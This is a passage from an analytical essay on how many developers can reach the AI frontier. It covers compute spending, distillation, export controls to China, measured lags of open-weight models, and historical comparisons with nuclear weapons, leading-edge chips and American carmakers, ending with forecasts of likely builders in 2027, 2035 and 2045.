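xAI shows the opposite. It had the largest known training run and has the largest known data centre, yet in April 2026 it released a model nine points behind the leader. Anthropic, meanwhile, was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in compute in 2025 and was level with it by mid-2026. Among companies with budgets of the same order, then, money doesn't settle the ranking. With half the leader's budget, the formula gives a lag of only about three months, which better research or a well-timed release can make up.

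*Keeping up with the GPTs* examines how far better research could make up for a tenfold gap. A follower could invent better methods faster than the leaders, copy theirs, or train on the outputs of their models, which the industry calls distillation. The essay argues that the first is doubtful, because experiments need compute and the richest laboratories also hire many of the best researchers. Leaders can copy followers too, so copying doesn't favour the poorer side by much. Distillation is more promising and might make a small budget go several times further, but probably not ten times. If it made the follower's compute three times as effective, the 1.2-year lag in the first example would fall to about seven months.

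### Who gains when AI gets cheaper

When training becomes more efficient, more developers can reach a given level of capability, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Each developer can also reach a higher level with the same money, which they call the performance effect. A small developer can now do what the largest could do before, but the largest has new capabilities by then. In Pilz and colleagues' model, the biggest spenders therefore discover each new capability first, including the dangerous ones, and have it to themselves for a while before it spreads to other developers.

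They also thought the real world favoured leaders more than this model does. Leaders increase their spending faster than others, keep their best methods secret and, in some cases, design their own chips. OpenAI published the architecture and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4. If AI systems take over more of the research, leaders could also use their stronger models to find improvements that followers don't get. In the formula, f would then be higher for the leader than for everyone else, and the lag would keep growing even at a constant share of spending.

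A ceiling on performance could reverse this. Classifiers of handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and larger budgets have improved them very little since. The leader barely improves near such a ceiling, while others continue to catch up.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argued that language models will go the same way even if leaders never stop increasing their budgets. They compared a developer whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" one that spends 1,000 dollars forever, using a standard estimate of how training loss falls with compute. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. With C as effective compute, they used:

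loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7, and each further reduction takes more compute than the last. The meek developer's effective compute still grows nearly fourfold a year because chips and algorithms improve. The difference in loss between the two developers widens for a little over three years and then shrinks towards zero. It starts to shrink after about ten years under an older estimate, in which loss falls more slowly.

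This is consistent with the formula for the lag. On Gundlach's own figures, the meek developer falls almost six months further behind every year, but the loss gap still shrinks because each year of progress at the frontier reduces the loss by less than the year before. Whether the field converges therefore depends on whether people care about the remaining difference.

The evidence for convergence is mixed so far. Gundlach and colleagues found that models within a fixed price range had come much closer to the best models on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. But when they compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing. They were also unsure whether their argument holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, since it assumes that models learn from a fixed body of human text. This limitation is serious because developers now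 rely on both.

A follow-up paper, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), works out when the gap between leading and cheaper models closes. If a measure of performance has an upper limit, the gap always closes in the end. If it has none, the gap closes only when performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. The gap can therefore close on one measure of a skill and persist on another. A model's chance of completing a one-hour programming task can't exceed 100 per cent, so cheaper models eventually catch up. The length of the longest task that a model completes half the time has no obvious limit, and on that measure the leaders keep pulling away.

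Chess shows how both can be true. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a bigger computer makes no difference against humans, though it still helps against another chess program.

Transformative AI may reward both reaching a certain level of capability and being ahead of other developers. If it begins when AI can automate AI research, developers that spend less will reach that threshold some time after the leader. But the leader could by then run more or better automated researchers than they can. Fogelson and colleagues note that even if all models converge in the long run, rewards for being first can go to the best-funded developer, because it is still slightly ahead at any particular date. They also warn that the gap can widen for a long time before it closes. If transformative AI is only a few years away, convergence may come too late to add developers.

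### Export controls and Chinese chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, so a Chinese developer's fraction b depends on policy as well as money. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. The essay offers a low-confidence guess that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers had not changed much, which would explain why the capability gap had not either.

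The essay predicts that the gap between American and Chinese developers will narrow little over the next two or three years. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips, while Chinese companies face US export controls and rely on a domestic chip industry that can't expand quickly. They can partly compensate by smuggling chips or renting computing power abroad, but Z.ai's Tang Jie has said that the gap may be widening. The essay's longer-term forecast is much less certain, because Chinese chip production is more likely to catch up given more time, and Washington could loosen or tighten the controls.

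With g = 2.4 and f = 3, the Chinese lag would grow from 14 months to 18 if b fell from a tenth to a twentieth. If domestic chips or looser controls raised b to three tenths, the lag would shrink to seven months. Controls that halve a rival's compute therefore add about four months to its lag, and adding another four would require halving its compute again. Fogelson and colleagues similarly conclude that, for any capability with an upper limit, controls delay a rival that keeps improving but do not stop it permanently.

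Chinese developers are limited by money as well as chips. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Even if the chip controls ended, most of the six would need a rich parent company or the state to pay for AI development at the frontier. Alibaba's AI unit has such a parent, and the government could fund the others if it regarded AI as a strategic priority. If transformative AI comes later, the most likely change is therefore that one or more Chinese developers reach the frontier. That would change whose agreement is needed, even if the number of frontier developers hardly grew.

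### How long spending can keep growing

Training costs can't grow at the present rate for decades. If they started at 400 million dollars, ten times the estimate for GPT-4, and grew 3.5-fold a year, a single run would cost a trillion dollars in a little over six years. At 2.4-fold a year, it would take about nine years. A research budget ten times the cost of the final run would reach a trillion dollars two or three years sooner.

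Some limits are already visible. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, more slowly than spending at either OpenAI or Anthropic, so those companies can keep outgrowing supply only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that chip production could not accelerate to match without dramatic economic changes. It also found that capital spending at five of the largest cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow during 2026.

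Anthropic has committed to spending about 895 billion dollars, nearly all of it on computing, with about 70 billion due within a year. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* points out that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to afford this. Its quarterly revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, to 11.6 billion dollars, but grew by less than 50 percent in the third.

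Growth could still continue for several years. Anthropic held about 132 billion dollars in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Epoch AI judged in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow for lack of data or energy, continue as before, or accelerate sharply if AI speeds up AI research.

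If transformative AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, an organisation that has not already started will have hardly any time to build a large data centre, and the leaders' budgets will probably still be growing. If it arrives in 2045, that growth will almost certainly have slowed. More organisations could then compete, but only if spending levels off at an amount they can afford. If it levels off too high, most will still be excluded, much as the rising cost of factories drove most companies out of making the most advanced semiconductors. A few dozen large companies and governments could afford to match the leaders at about 12 billion dollars a year, roughly what Anthropic now spends on computing for research and internal use, but hardly any could at a trillion dollars a year.

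## How capabilities spread to other developers

A developer that can't match the leaders' spending can still use their work. It can train its own models on the answers the leaders' models give, or download those models if they are published. It can also read published research, hire a rival's staff, or steal its work. Any of these saves the developer some of the cost of discovery, but it still has to get the chips for its next model.

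### What a follower gets and what it still lacks

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets a working system at the level its developer had reached, and pays only to run it. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, as of August 2025, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards and that its developer can never withdraw it.

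A downloaded model usually comes without its training data, much of its training code and the results of failed experiments. A developer that trains the model further skips the long first stage of training but has to keep the original developer's design and size. India's Sarvam began this way. To build a clearly stronger model, a developer needs its own data, chips and staff.

Companies routinely use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion can be enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their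 progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

Distillation can copy a lot of a model's behaviour, though less of it into smaller models. R1 scored 71.5 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on its answers scored 62.1, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8. To go further, a follower still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning, which strong reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires. The leaders now put much of their effort into this training. Qian cites an estimate in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, will take 55 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from about 5 per cent in early 2024.

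The stronger model's owner can also make distillation harder. Anthropic described better defences in October 2026, and leading developers now hide more of their models' reasoning. Tom's Hardware relays a report that this is causing problems for DeepSeek.

Published research gives other developers an idea and some evidence that it works, but they still need experiments, and therefore compute, to find out which details matter. Sometimes just knowing that something can be done helps. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining its training method, and several competitors had their own reasoning models within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But Epoch AI, which collected these cases, points out that even a follower that understood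 a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would have moved on by then. Publication may also affect the pace of the whole field, and in one formal model full publication slows the race.

People who move to another developer bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a large training run from breaking down. Anthropic's founders brought such knowledge from OpenAI. People who move can't bring their old employer's chips, and they aren't allowed to take its code or data.

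The movement of staff between China and the United States seems to favour the United States. Qian reports that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. The exceptions include Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu. However, the sample leaves out researchers who never moved to America. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, more and more of the top researchers educated in China stay there to work.

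Estimates of the pay gap between American and Chinese developers differ a lot. Qian puts Chinese salaries at roughly an eighth of American ones. Epoch AI, which compared only early-career researchers and adjusted for purchasing power, found that OpenAI and Anthropic pay about twice as much as DeepSeek. Qian adds that a shortage of chips makes Chinese developers less attractive to researchers, because they have less freedom to try new ideas there.

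Someone who steals a model's weights gets roughly what they would get by downloading an open model, except that the stolen model may be the victim's best and may never have been meant for release. The thief could use it immediately, including for research or to generate training data, but it would become outdated like any other model. Stolen methods might be more useful over several years, though only to someone with the chips and staff to apply them. In January 2026, an American jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. His files described Google's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres. Successful thefts may never become public, so outsiders can't tell how much theft has contributed to the spread of capabilities.

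### How far behind the open models are

Evaluators usually take the best open-weight model and ask how long ago a closed model was equally good. Epoch AI did this for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and got an average of four months. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Epoch's rule favors open models, because it counts an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. When Epoch required the open model to score higher, the lag for 2026 grew from four months to six. The average gap was eight ECI points, or about seven months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. The rise in the lag from three months to four is smaller than the difference made by the choice of rule, so it is weak evidence that the gap is widening.

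AISI tested models on 70 short cyber tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks, where they had to plan and carry out dozens of steps by themselves. It estimated that two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, lagged by four to seven months. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities, or assuming that open models would soon match the large jumps that two closed models had made in April 2026.

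The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested V4-Pro on cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered the same fields except abstract reasoning. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the most recent figures, based on an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparing models over time.

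| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network attacks | More than 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Four fields | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber only | 4 months |
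| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 2 months at release, 3 by 3 December |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General index | 6 months |

In the simulated attacks, V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and hadn't been the best at cyber work even when new. AISI's range of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, although AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because there were fewer of them. In both of AISI's tests, open models did relatively better on short tasks than on long ones, which probably matters for automating research.

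### Why the real gap may be larger or smaller

A developer can make its model look closer to the frontier than it is by tuning it to public benchmarks. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4-Pro was about as capable as closed models two months older. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, included some that weren't public, and found V4-Pro level with GPT-5, which was eight months older. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 scored 42 on a private software test, against 78 for GPT-5.5. It came within two points of GPT-5.5 on three sets of competition mathematics, but both models scored close to 100 per cent, so those sets could hardly have shown a difference. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

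Some errors make the followers look worse than they are. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a poorly configured copy can lower the score. That can't explain the long lags CAISI found, since CAISI ran the weights on rented servers it set up itself. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. A follower may also keep its best model closed, as Alibaba does with the larger Qwen 4, so comparisons of open models leave it out.

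The remaining gap may not matter much to many customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow fast. By contrast, they thought nobody had used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work.

A model can also catch up overall while remaining far behind in one dangerous area. In May 2026, Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on important benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presented this as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink.

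But the two government institutes then tested K3's cyber skills together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 tasks, while the leading models achieved it in 20 on average. K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the two best models completed it in six and seven. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation may explain the gap, but a shortage of compute could produce the same result. Whatever the cause, the test results are more consistent with Amodei's estimate than the benchmarks were.

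### Catching up and leading

Comparisons with released models can understate how far open models lag behind the best models that exist, because in 2026 the leading companies held some of theirs back. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April, and OpenAI later limited access to a model with strong cyber skills. CAISI tested Mythos Preview on exploit development, where it scored 57 per cent. GPT-5.5, a public model, scored 41 per cent with its outer safeguards switched off, and GLM-5.2, the best open model, scored 21 per cent. On this test, GLM-5.2 trailed Mythos Preview by almost twice as many points as it trailed GPT-5.5.

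Followers also have models they haven't released yet. The lag between what two developers can build is the measured lag plus the leader's delay before release, minus the follower's. If the leader used a model internally for three months before releasing it and the follower waited two weeks, a measured lag of six months would mean a true lag of eight and a half. Withholding a model can make the lag harder to see. It can also make the lag longer, because followers can't distil a model they can't query.

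All the figures so far measure the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two can differ widely. Open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. Yet Llama 3.1 405B, the model that did it, was only 71 days behind the frontier at its release by Raschka's count, which uses a different set of tests. The frontier had advanced slowly for a year, so a model that matched GPT-4 was close to it.

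If AI speeds up AI research, a follower could instead need longer than its backward-looking lag to reach the leader's current level. Suppose a follower is six months behind when the leader's models begin to make the leader's research five times faster. Six months later, the follower reaches the level at which the leader's acceleration began. The leader, gaining 70 points a year instead of 14, has meanwhile gained 35 points, about the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro. The backward-looking lag is still six months, but if the follower continues at 14 points a year, it will need two and a half years to reach the leader's current level.

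The follower's own models might then give it the same help, and it would stay six months behind. But automated researchers run on chips, and 80,000 Hours estimates that the US has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. The fivefold figure is only an illustration, and nobody knows how large the effect will be. Still, a published lag of a few months does not show that followers will remain close during takeoff.

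Followers have sometimes developed important methods. DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for long texts, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute and grades several answers to the same question against one another. Having few chips may encourage such work, since a company can take more risks with a small training run than with a huge one. But DeepSeek published both methods, so richer developers could adopt them. Epoch AI observes that modern large language models, scaling laws and reasoning models came from Google and OpenAI.

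Some followers have still taken the lead. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google in language models. Anthropic did something similar with people who had gained their expertise at OpenAI. Both companies raised enough money to buy compute on the leaders' scale. None of the three developers that have led Epoch's index since GPT-4 releases mainly open-weight models.

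Most of these channels spread capabilities within months or a few years. Followers could therefore learn little more from the leaders if transformative AI came in 2045 instead of 2030, though more of them might have the chips and money to use what they learned.

### What could end open releases near the frontier

Companies attach very different conditions to their weights. Meta's Llama licences let most businesses use the models for free but required those with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Mistral released its first models under the permissive Apache licence and later kept some stronger ones closed, including Medium 3. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and expressly permitted distillation. Xiaomi has used the same licence for its MiMo models. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 required very large commercial products to display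 the model's name.

Developers' policies on releasing open models can change quickly. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models in July 2024, but in April 2026 Meta offered Muse Spark only as a closed service. Baidu moved from closed to open when it released ERNIE 4.5 in 2025, citing DeepSeek's example.

Companies with a leading model to sell tend to release the weights of weaker ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came out two days before GPT-5 in August 2025 and scored nine points lower on Epoch's index. A company that trails has more reason to give away its best model, because free weights attract users who would otherwise choose a better model. That reason weakens as the company catches up, so it could then stop releasing its models openly.

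Developers also have a financial reason to keep their models closed, since it is hard to earn much from a model that anyone can run. CAISI notes that Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value of about $65 billion in July 2026. Its shareholders evidently expect its revenue to grow a great deal.

Chinese developers may also run short of chips before they change their minds about openness. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware relayed a Reuters report that Z.ai had postponed releases after losing access to advanced chips, and wrote that Washington had tightened its rules on renting such chips to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware estimated that Chinese models, then three to six months behind, could fall nine months behind if distillation also became harder. That is a guess, and a few days later Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro only three months behind. But Moonshot trained that model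 before the new limits could have had much effect.

A government could forbid publication to prevent misuse or to keep a valuable technology in the country. A ban in China alone would leave American open models available, and the best of these is no longer far behind. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026 and can earn money by renting out the computers that run it, even if the weights are free. If every company stopped publishing, the existing models would stay in circulation, but developers that depend on them would fall another month behind with each month of progress at the frontier.

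## What happened to the number of makers in other technologies

Nuclear weapons, advanced computer chips and American cars have much longer histories than frontier AI, and there are counts of how many countries or companies made them at different dates. These counts are a way to test the assumption that more time means more makers.

### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. President Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, feared that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, and that an American president in the 1970s could face as many as 25. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists nine: the original four plus China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. South Africa also built six bombs but dismantled them around 1990.

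Kennedy meant his numbers as a warning of what would happen if talks on banning nuclear tests failed. The talks partly succeeded that summer, producing a treaty that banned all tests except those underground, and by September, according to Kennedy, more than 90 governments had signed it. But an earlier forecast of his did not depend on the talks failing. Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) quotes him as expecting 10, 15 or 20 nuclear nations by the end of 1964 because of new inventions. There were five at the end of that year.

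Cost kept some countries out, though it can't explain the low number of nuclear powers by itself. The United States spent about 2 billion dollars on the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, and most of that went to plants that produced the explosive material. Later countries didn't need to match the latest American weapons. Kennedy pointed out that a newcomer might test 10 or 15 times and still fall far short of them, but that a bomb two or three times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was dreadful enough. North Korea built a bomb despite being among the world's poorest countries. West Germany and Japan could easily have paid for one but never built it.

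Both had an American promise of protection. In February 1963, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Nuclear Arms in Europe*, Kennedy assured his allies that American troops would stay in Europe as long as the Europeans wanted them, and offered them a say in managing a joint nuclear force. The joint force was never created, but the troops stayed. Washington also used its position as protector to press South Korea and Taiwan to give up their weapons programmes. It had less success with France, which doubted the promise and built its own bomb.

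A bomb also needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Making either takes large, specialised plants that are hard to hide, and few countries can supply the equipment. In 1974 India tested a device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and the main supplier countries then agreed on common export rules. These rules had gaps. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took enrichment designs from his workplace in the Netherlands, used them in Pakistan's programme and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

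The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, let the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons. All other members promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment to disarmament talks. Three countries have tested their first bomb since then. India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal three years before its first test. The treaty may have kept the number of new nuclear powers low, but its effect is hard to separate from its members' intentions, because countries that wanted a bomb had good reason to stay out. The number of nuclear powers may also rise again. In June 2026 the director of SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that published Kristensen and Korda's count, warned that some world leaders were advocating nuclear weapons, according to The Wire's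 *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads mounted on missiles during peacetime*.

### Leading-edge chips

The number of companies with a plant able to make the most advanced chips fell from 25 in 2002–03 to four in 2014–16: Intel, Samsung, TSMC and GlobalFoundries (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021, *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*).

The industry names each generation of chips in nanometres, and a smaller number means more densely packed circuits. In 2019 TSMC was making 7-nanometre chips, while GlobalFoundries, Taiwan's UMC and China's SMIC had only reached 12 or 14, according to EMSNow's *Revenue per Wafer Rising As Demand Grows for sub-7nm IC Processes*. WikiChip, an online reference work, counted three companies making the most advanced chips in 2020. The number making such chips to other companies' designs fell from about six to two within a decade, according to SVMI's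 *Foundry Wars Begin*.

The price of a semiconductor plant rose 11 per cent a year over 25 years and reached about 7 billion dollars in 2017. ICLE, an American think tank, puts the cost of an advanced plant at 10 to 20 billion dollars. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors* cites Rock's Law, an industry rule of thumb that the price doubles every four years. The measured rate is slower, with the price taking almost seven years to double.

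Thompson and Spanuth estimate that costs rose by 13 per cent a year, including the cost of developing each new process, while the chip market grew by only 5 per cent. A company with a constant share of the market would have found each generation harder to afford. The companies that stayed could pay because others left. If the number of companies sharing a market equally falls from 25 to four, each remaining company's share rises from 4 per cent to 25 per cent. Over the whole period, that gives each one about 14 per cent a year in extra sales, which together with market growth more than covers the rising costs. The actual shares were far from equal. Intel already dominated the market, so it had less to gain from other companies' departures, and its fixed costs rose from 60 per cent of its variable costs to over 100 per cent in a decade.

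Thompson and Spanuth calculated that if these trends continued, the market would support only one leading-edge manufacturer by some date between 2026 and 2032. They expected that manufacturers would instead bring out new generations more slowly. TSMC, Samsung and Intel have all since introduced chips of roughly the 2-nanometre generation, so the field hasn't yet shrunk to one.

Governments can also pay for makers that the market would not support. Japan's government has backed a new company, Rapidus, to make 2-nanometre chips, and SMIC has reached about 7 nanometres with Chinese state support despite American export controls. Companies that stop making the most advanced chips often stay in business. According to Communications of the ACM, GlobalFoundries and others could still build very powerful products with older technology, and more and more customers saw no need for the most expensive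 kind.

### American carmakers

*The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital* (Klepper, 2001) traces all 725 companies that made cars for sale in the United States between 1895 and 1966. The number in business peaked at 272 in 1909 and had fallen to nine by 1941, even though the market for cars grew strongly. In 1907 alone 82 companies entered, but only 15 entered from 1923 to 1966. After 1930, General Motors, Ford and Chrysler made over 80 per cent of the industry's output.

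Klepper's explanation is that research pays better for large firms. Suppose a carmaker spends 50,000 dollars on a method that saves 5 dollars a car. If it makes 100,000 cars, it saves 500,000 dollars, but if it makes 1,000, it saves only 5,000 and has lost most of its money. In slightly simplified notation, a firm's profit in each period, before any bad luck, is:

profit = (p − c + a × g(r)) × q − r − m

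Here p is the price of a car and c is the cost of making one with methods that everyone knows. The firm spends r on research, which lowers its cost per car by a × g(r), where a is its skill at research. Each extra dollar of research saves less than the one before. The firm makes q cars and pays m to expand.

A firm should keep increasing its research spending until the last dollar spent saves only a dollar. This happens when a × g′(r) × q = 1, where g′(r) is the rate at which g rises with spending. A firm with a larger q therefore does more research, which lowers its costs and raises its profit on each car. It then expands faster and has reason to do still more research.

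The model also assumes that all of a firm's rivals can copy an improvement for free one period after the firm makes it. The large firms still win because by then they have made the next improvement.

As firms expand, the price falls closer to c. At first the margin is wide enough that even companies that are bad at research can make a profit, so many enter. Later, only companies that can spread their research over many cars make a profit. Newcomers start too small to do this, so entry eventually stops, while existing firms keep leaving. Late entrants with the least skill at research are the most vulnerable.

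The survival records fit this account. Klepper divided the companies into those that entered before 1905, from 1905 to 1909, and later. All three groups survived at similar rates for about seven years, then the earlier entrants survived at higher rates. If a single event such as a major invention had caused the shakeout, the early entrants should have had their advantage when young and lost it with age. But the test used dates of entry and exit, not research budgets, so savings from larger factories might explain part of the pattern. *Scaling Production*, a later paper on Detroit's rise, also notes that Klepper relied mainly on survival data.

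Early entrants to the car industry had an advantage, but the three companies that came to dominate it grew out of companies that entered between 1901 and 1904, six to nine years after the industry began. Klepper found 145 companies with a founder who had come from another carmaker, and over time they survived better than companies whose founders had no relevant experience. Klepper (2007), in *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit as the Capital*, attributed founders' departures from older carmakers to disagreements inside those companies.

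Klepper chose to study cars and tyres because they are extreme cases. Klepper's lecture slides, in *Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries*, add penicillin and television as examples of shakeouts, and give lasers as an exception. Different customers need different kinds of laser, so research on one kind does little to help a company sell the others. A shakeout need not be permanent. After Klepper's data end in 1966, Japanese companies opened car factories in the United States, and the arrival of electric cars allowed Tesla to enter the market.

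### How far the cases resemble AI

| | Does the leading product cost more over time? | Are copies cheap? | Can anyone control the inputs? | Can the first maker stop the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | A first bomb became easier to build; large arsenals stayed expensive | No | Largely, through fissile material | Not alone, though alliances and treaties stopped many |
| Leading-edge chips | Yes, 11 per cent a year for a plant | No | Largely, through specialised machines | No, but leaders can outspend others |
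| American cars | Cars got cheaper, but competitive factories grew larger | Yes, after a delay | No | No |
| AI | Yes, several-fold a year for training | Yes, for models some months old | Partly, through chips | Nobody knows |

AI's rising costs look most like those of chip manufacturing. But the number of chipmakers fell because costs grew faster than sales, and it isn't clear that costs will outgrow sales in AI, where revenue has also grown very quickly. The comparison is weakest on copying, because an AI developer that has fallen behind can download an open-weight model, while a company that has fallen behind TSMC has no similar way to get a chip plant.

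The car industry is a better guide to the effects of easy copying. AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on research, and a discovery costs the same however many customers benefit from it. If Klepper is right, cheap copies could keep many followers in business for a while without bringing them level with the leaders. However, carmakers in Klepper's model close as soon as they would lose money, whereas investors support some AI developers through years of losses, and companies such as Google and Meta can pay for AI out of other income. The starting points also differ. Hundreds of small workshops could build a competitive car in 1909, but by even the looser count, only eight AI developers were near the frontier in June 2026.

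Nuclear weapons offer the closest comparison for control of inputs. CSET's *AI Chips* points out that the supply chain for advanced AI chips runs through the United States and a few allied democracies. According to the OECD, a plant needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to make chips at 5 nanometres or below. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells these machines. Controls on such inputs last only while the suppliers agree to forgo sales. Kennedy said in 1963 that there was always pressure to dilute the list of strategic goods that Western countries had agreed not to sell to the communist bloc. A country that can't buy an input may also learn to make it. Huawei, cut off from TSMC, accounted for about 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025 through a separate manufacturing chain, by Epoch AI's count.

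The nuclear case is a poor guide to who will want to build AI. A country can rely on an ally's bombs for protection, and no company could get rich by selling bombs on an open market, whereas a leading AI model can earn billions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also left its members free to generate nuclear power, and inspectors can measure whether uranium is enriched enough for a weapon. The same AI model may write ordinary software and help carry out a cyberattack, so banning it for its dangers could mean giving up its ordinary uses too.

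Other makers followed the first in all three cases. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years, until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. A group of American carmakers tried to use George Selden's patent on the petrol car to control who could enter the industry, until Ford defeated them in court in 1911. AI might differ if a developer's models took over AI research, because cars and chips did not design their own successors. The bomb is also a weak precedent for that situation, since it gave its owner power over other countries but did not help it invent a better bomb.

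These histories don't support a general rule that more time brings more makers. The number can rise, fall, or do one and then the other, so the first step in the argument for short timelines needs evidence about AI itself.

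## Forecasts of who would build it in 2027, 2035 or 2045

Most forecasts about advanced AI are about when it will arrive, and only a few cover who would build it. In its January 2026 note, Forethought names a likely builder for each of three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. That milestone is narrower than transformative AI, but Forethought treats the two as arriving close together.

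### The likely builder at three dates

If transformative AI arrives in 2027, Forethought thinks one of today's leading American companies will very probably build it. Governments and most industries would have barely adopted AI by then, and there would be no binding international agreement on it. Better software could then raise capabilities so fast that one company or government gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate all its rivals.

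If transformative AI arrives in 2035, an American developer will still probably build it first, though China has a substantial chance, especially if it can make its own advanced chips. The American leader might be one of today's companies, but another company or a government project may have overtaken those companies by then. There may also have been an AI winter, when progress stalls and company valuations crash. For 2045, Forethought gives China and the United States even odds of building it first, partly because a later takeoff would probably depend more on producing chips than on improving software, and China may be able to expand its factories faster.

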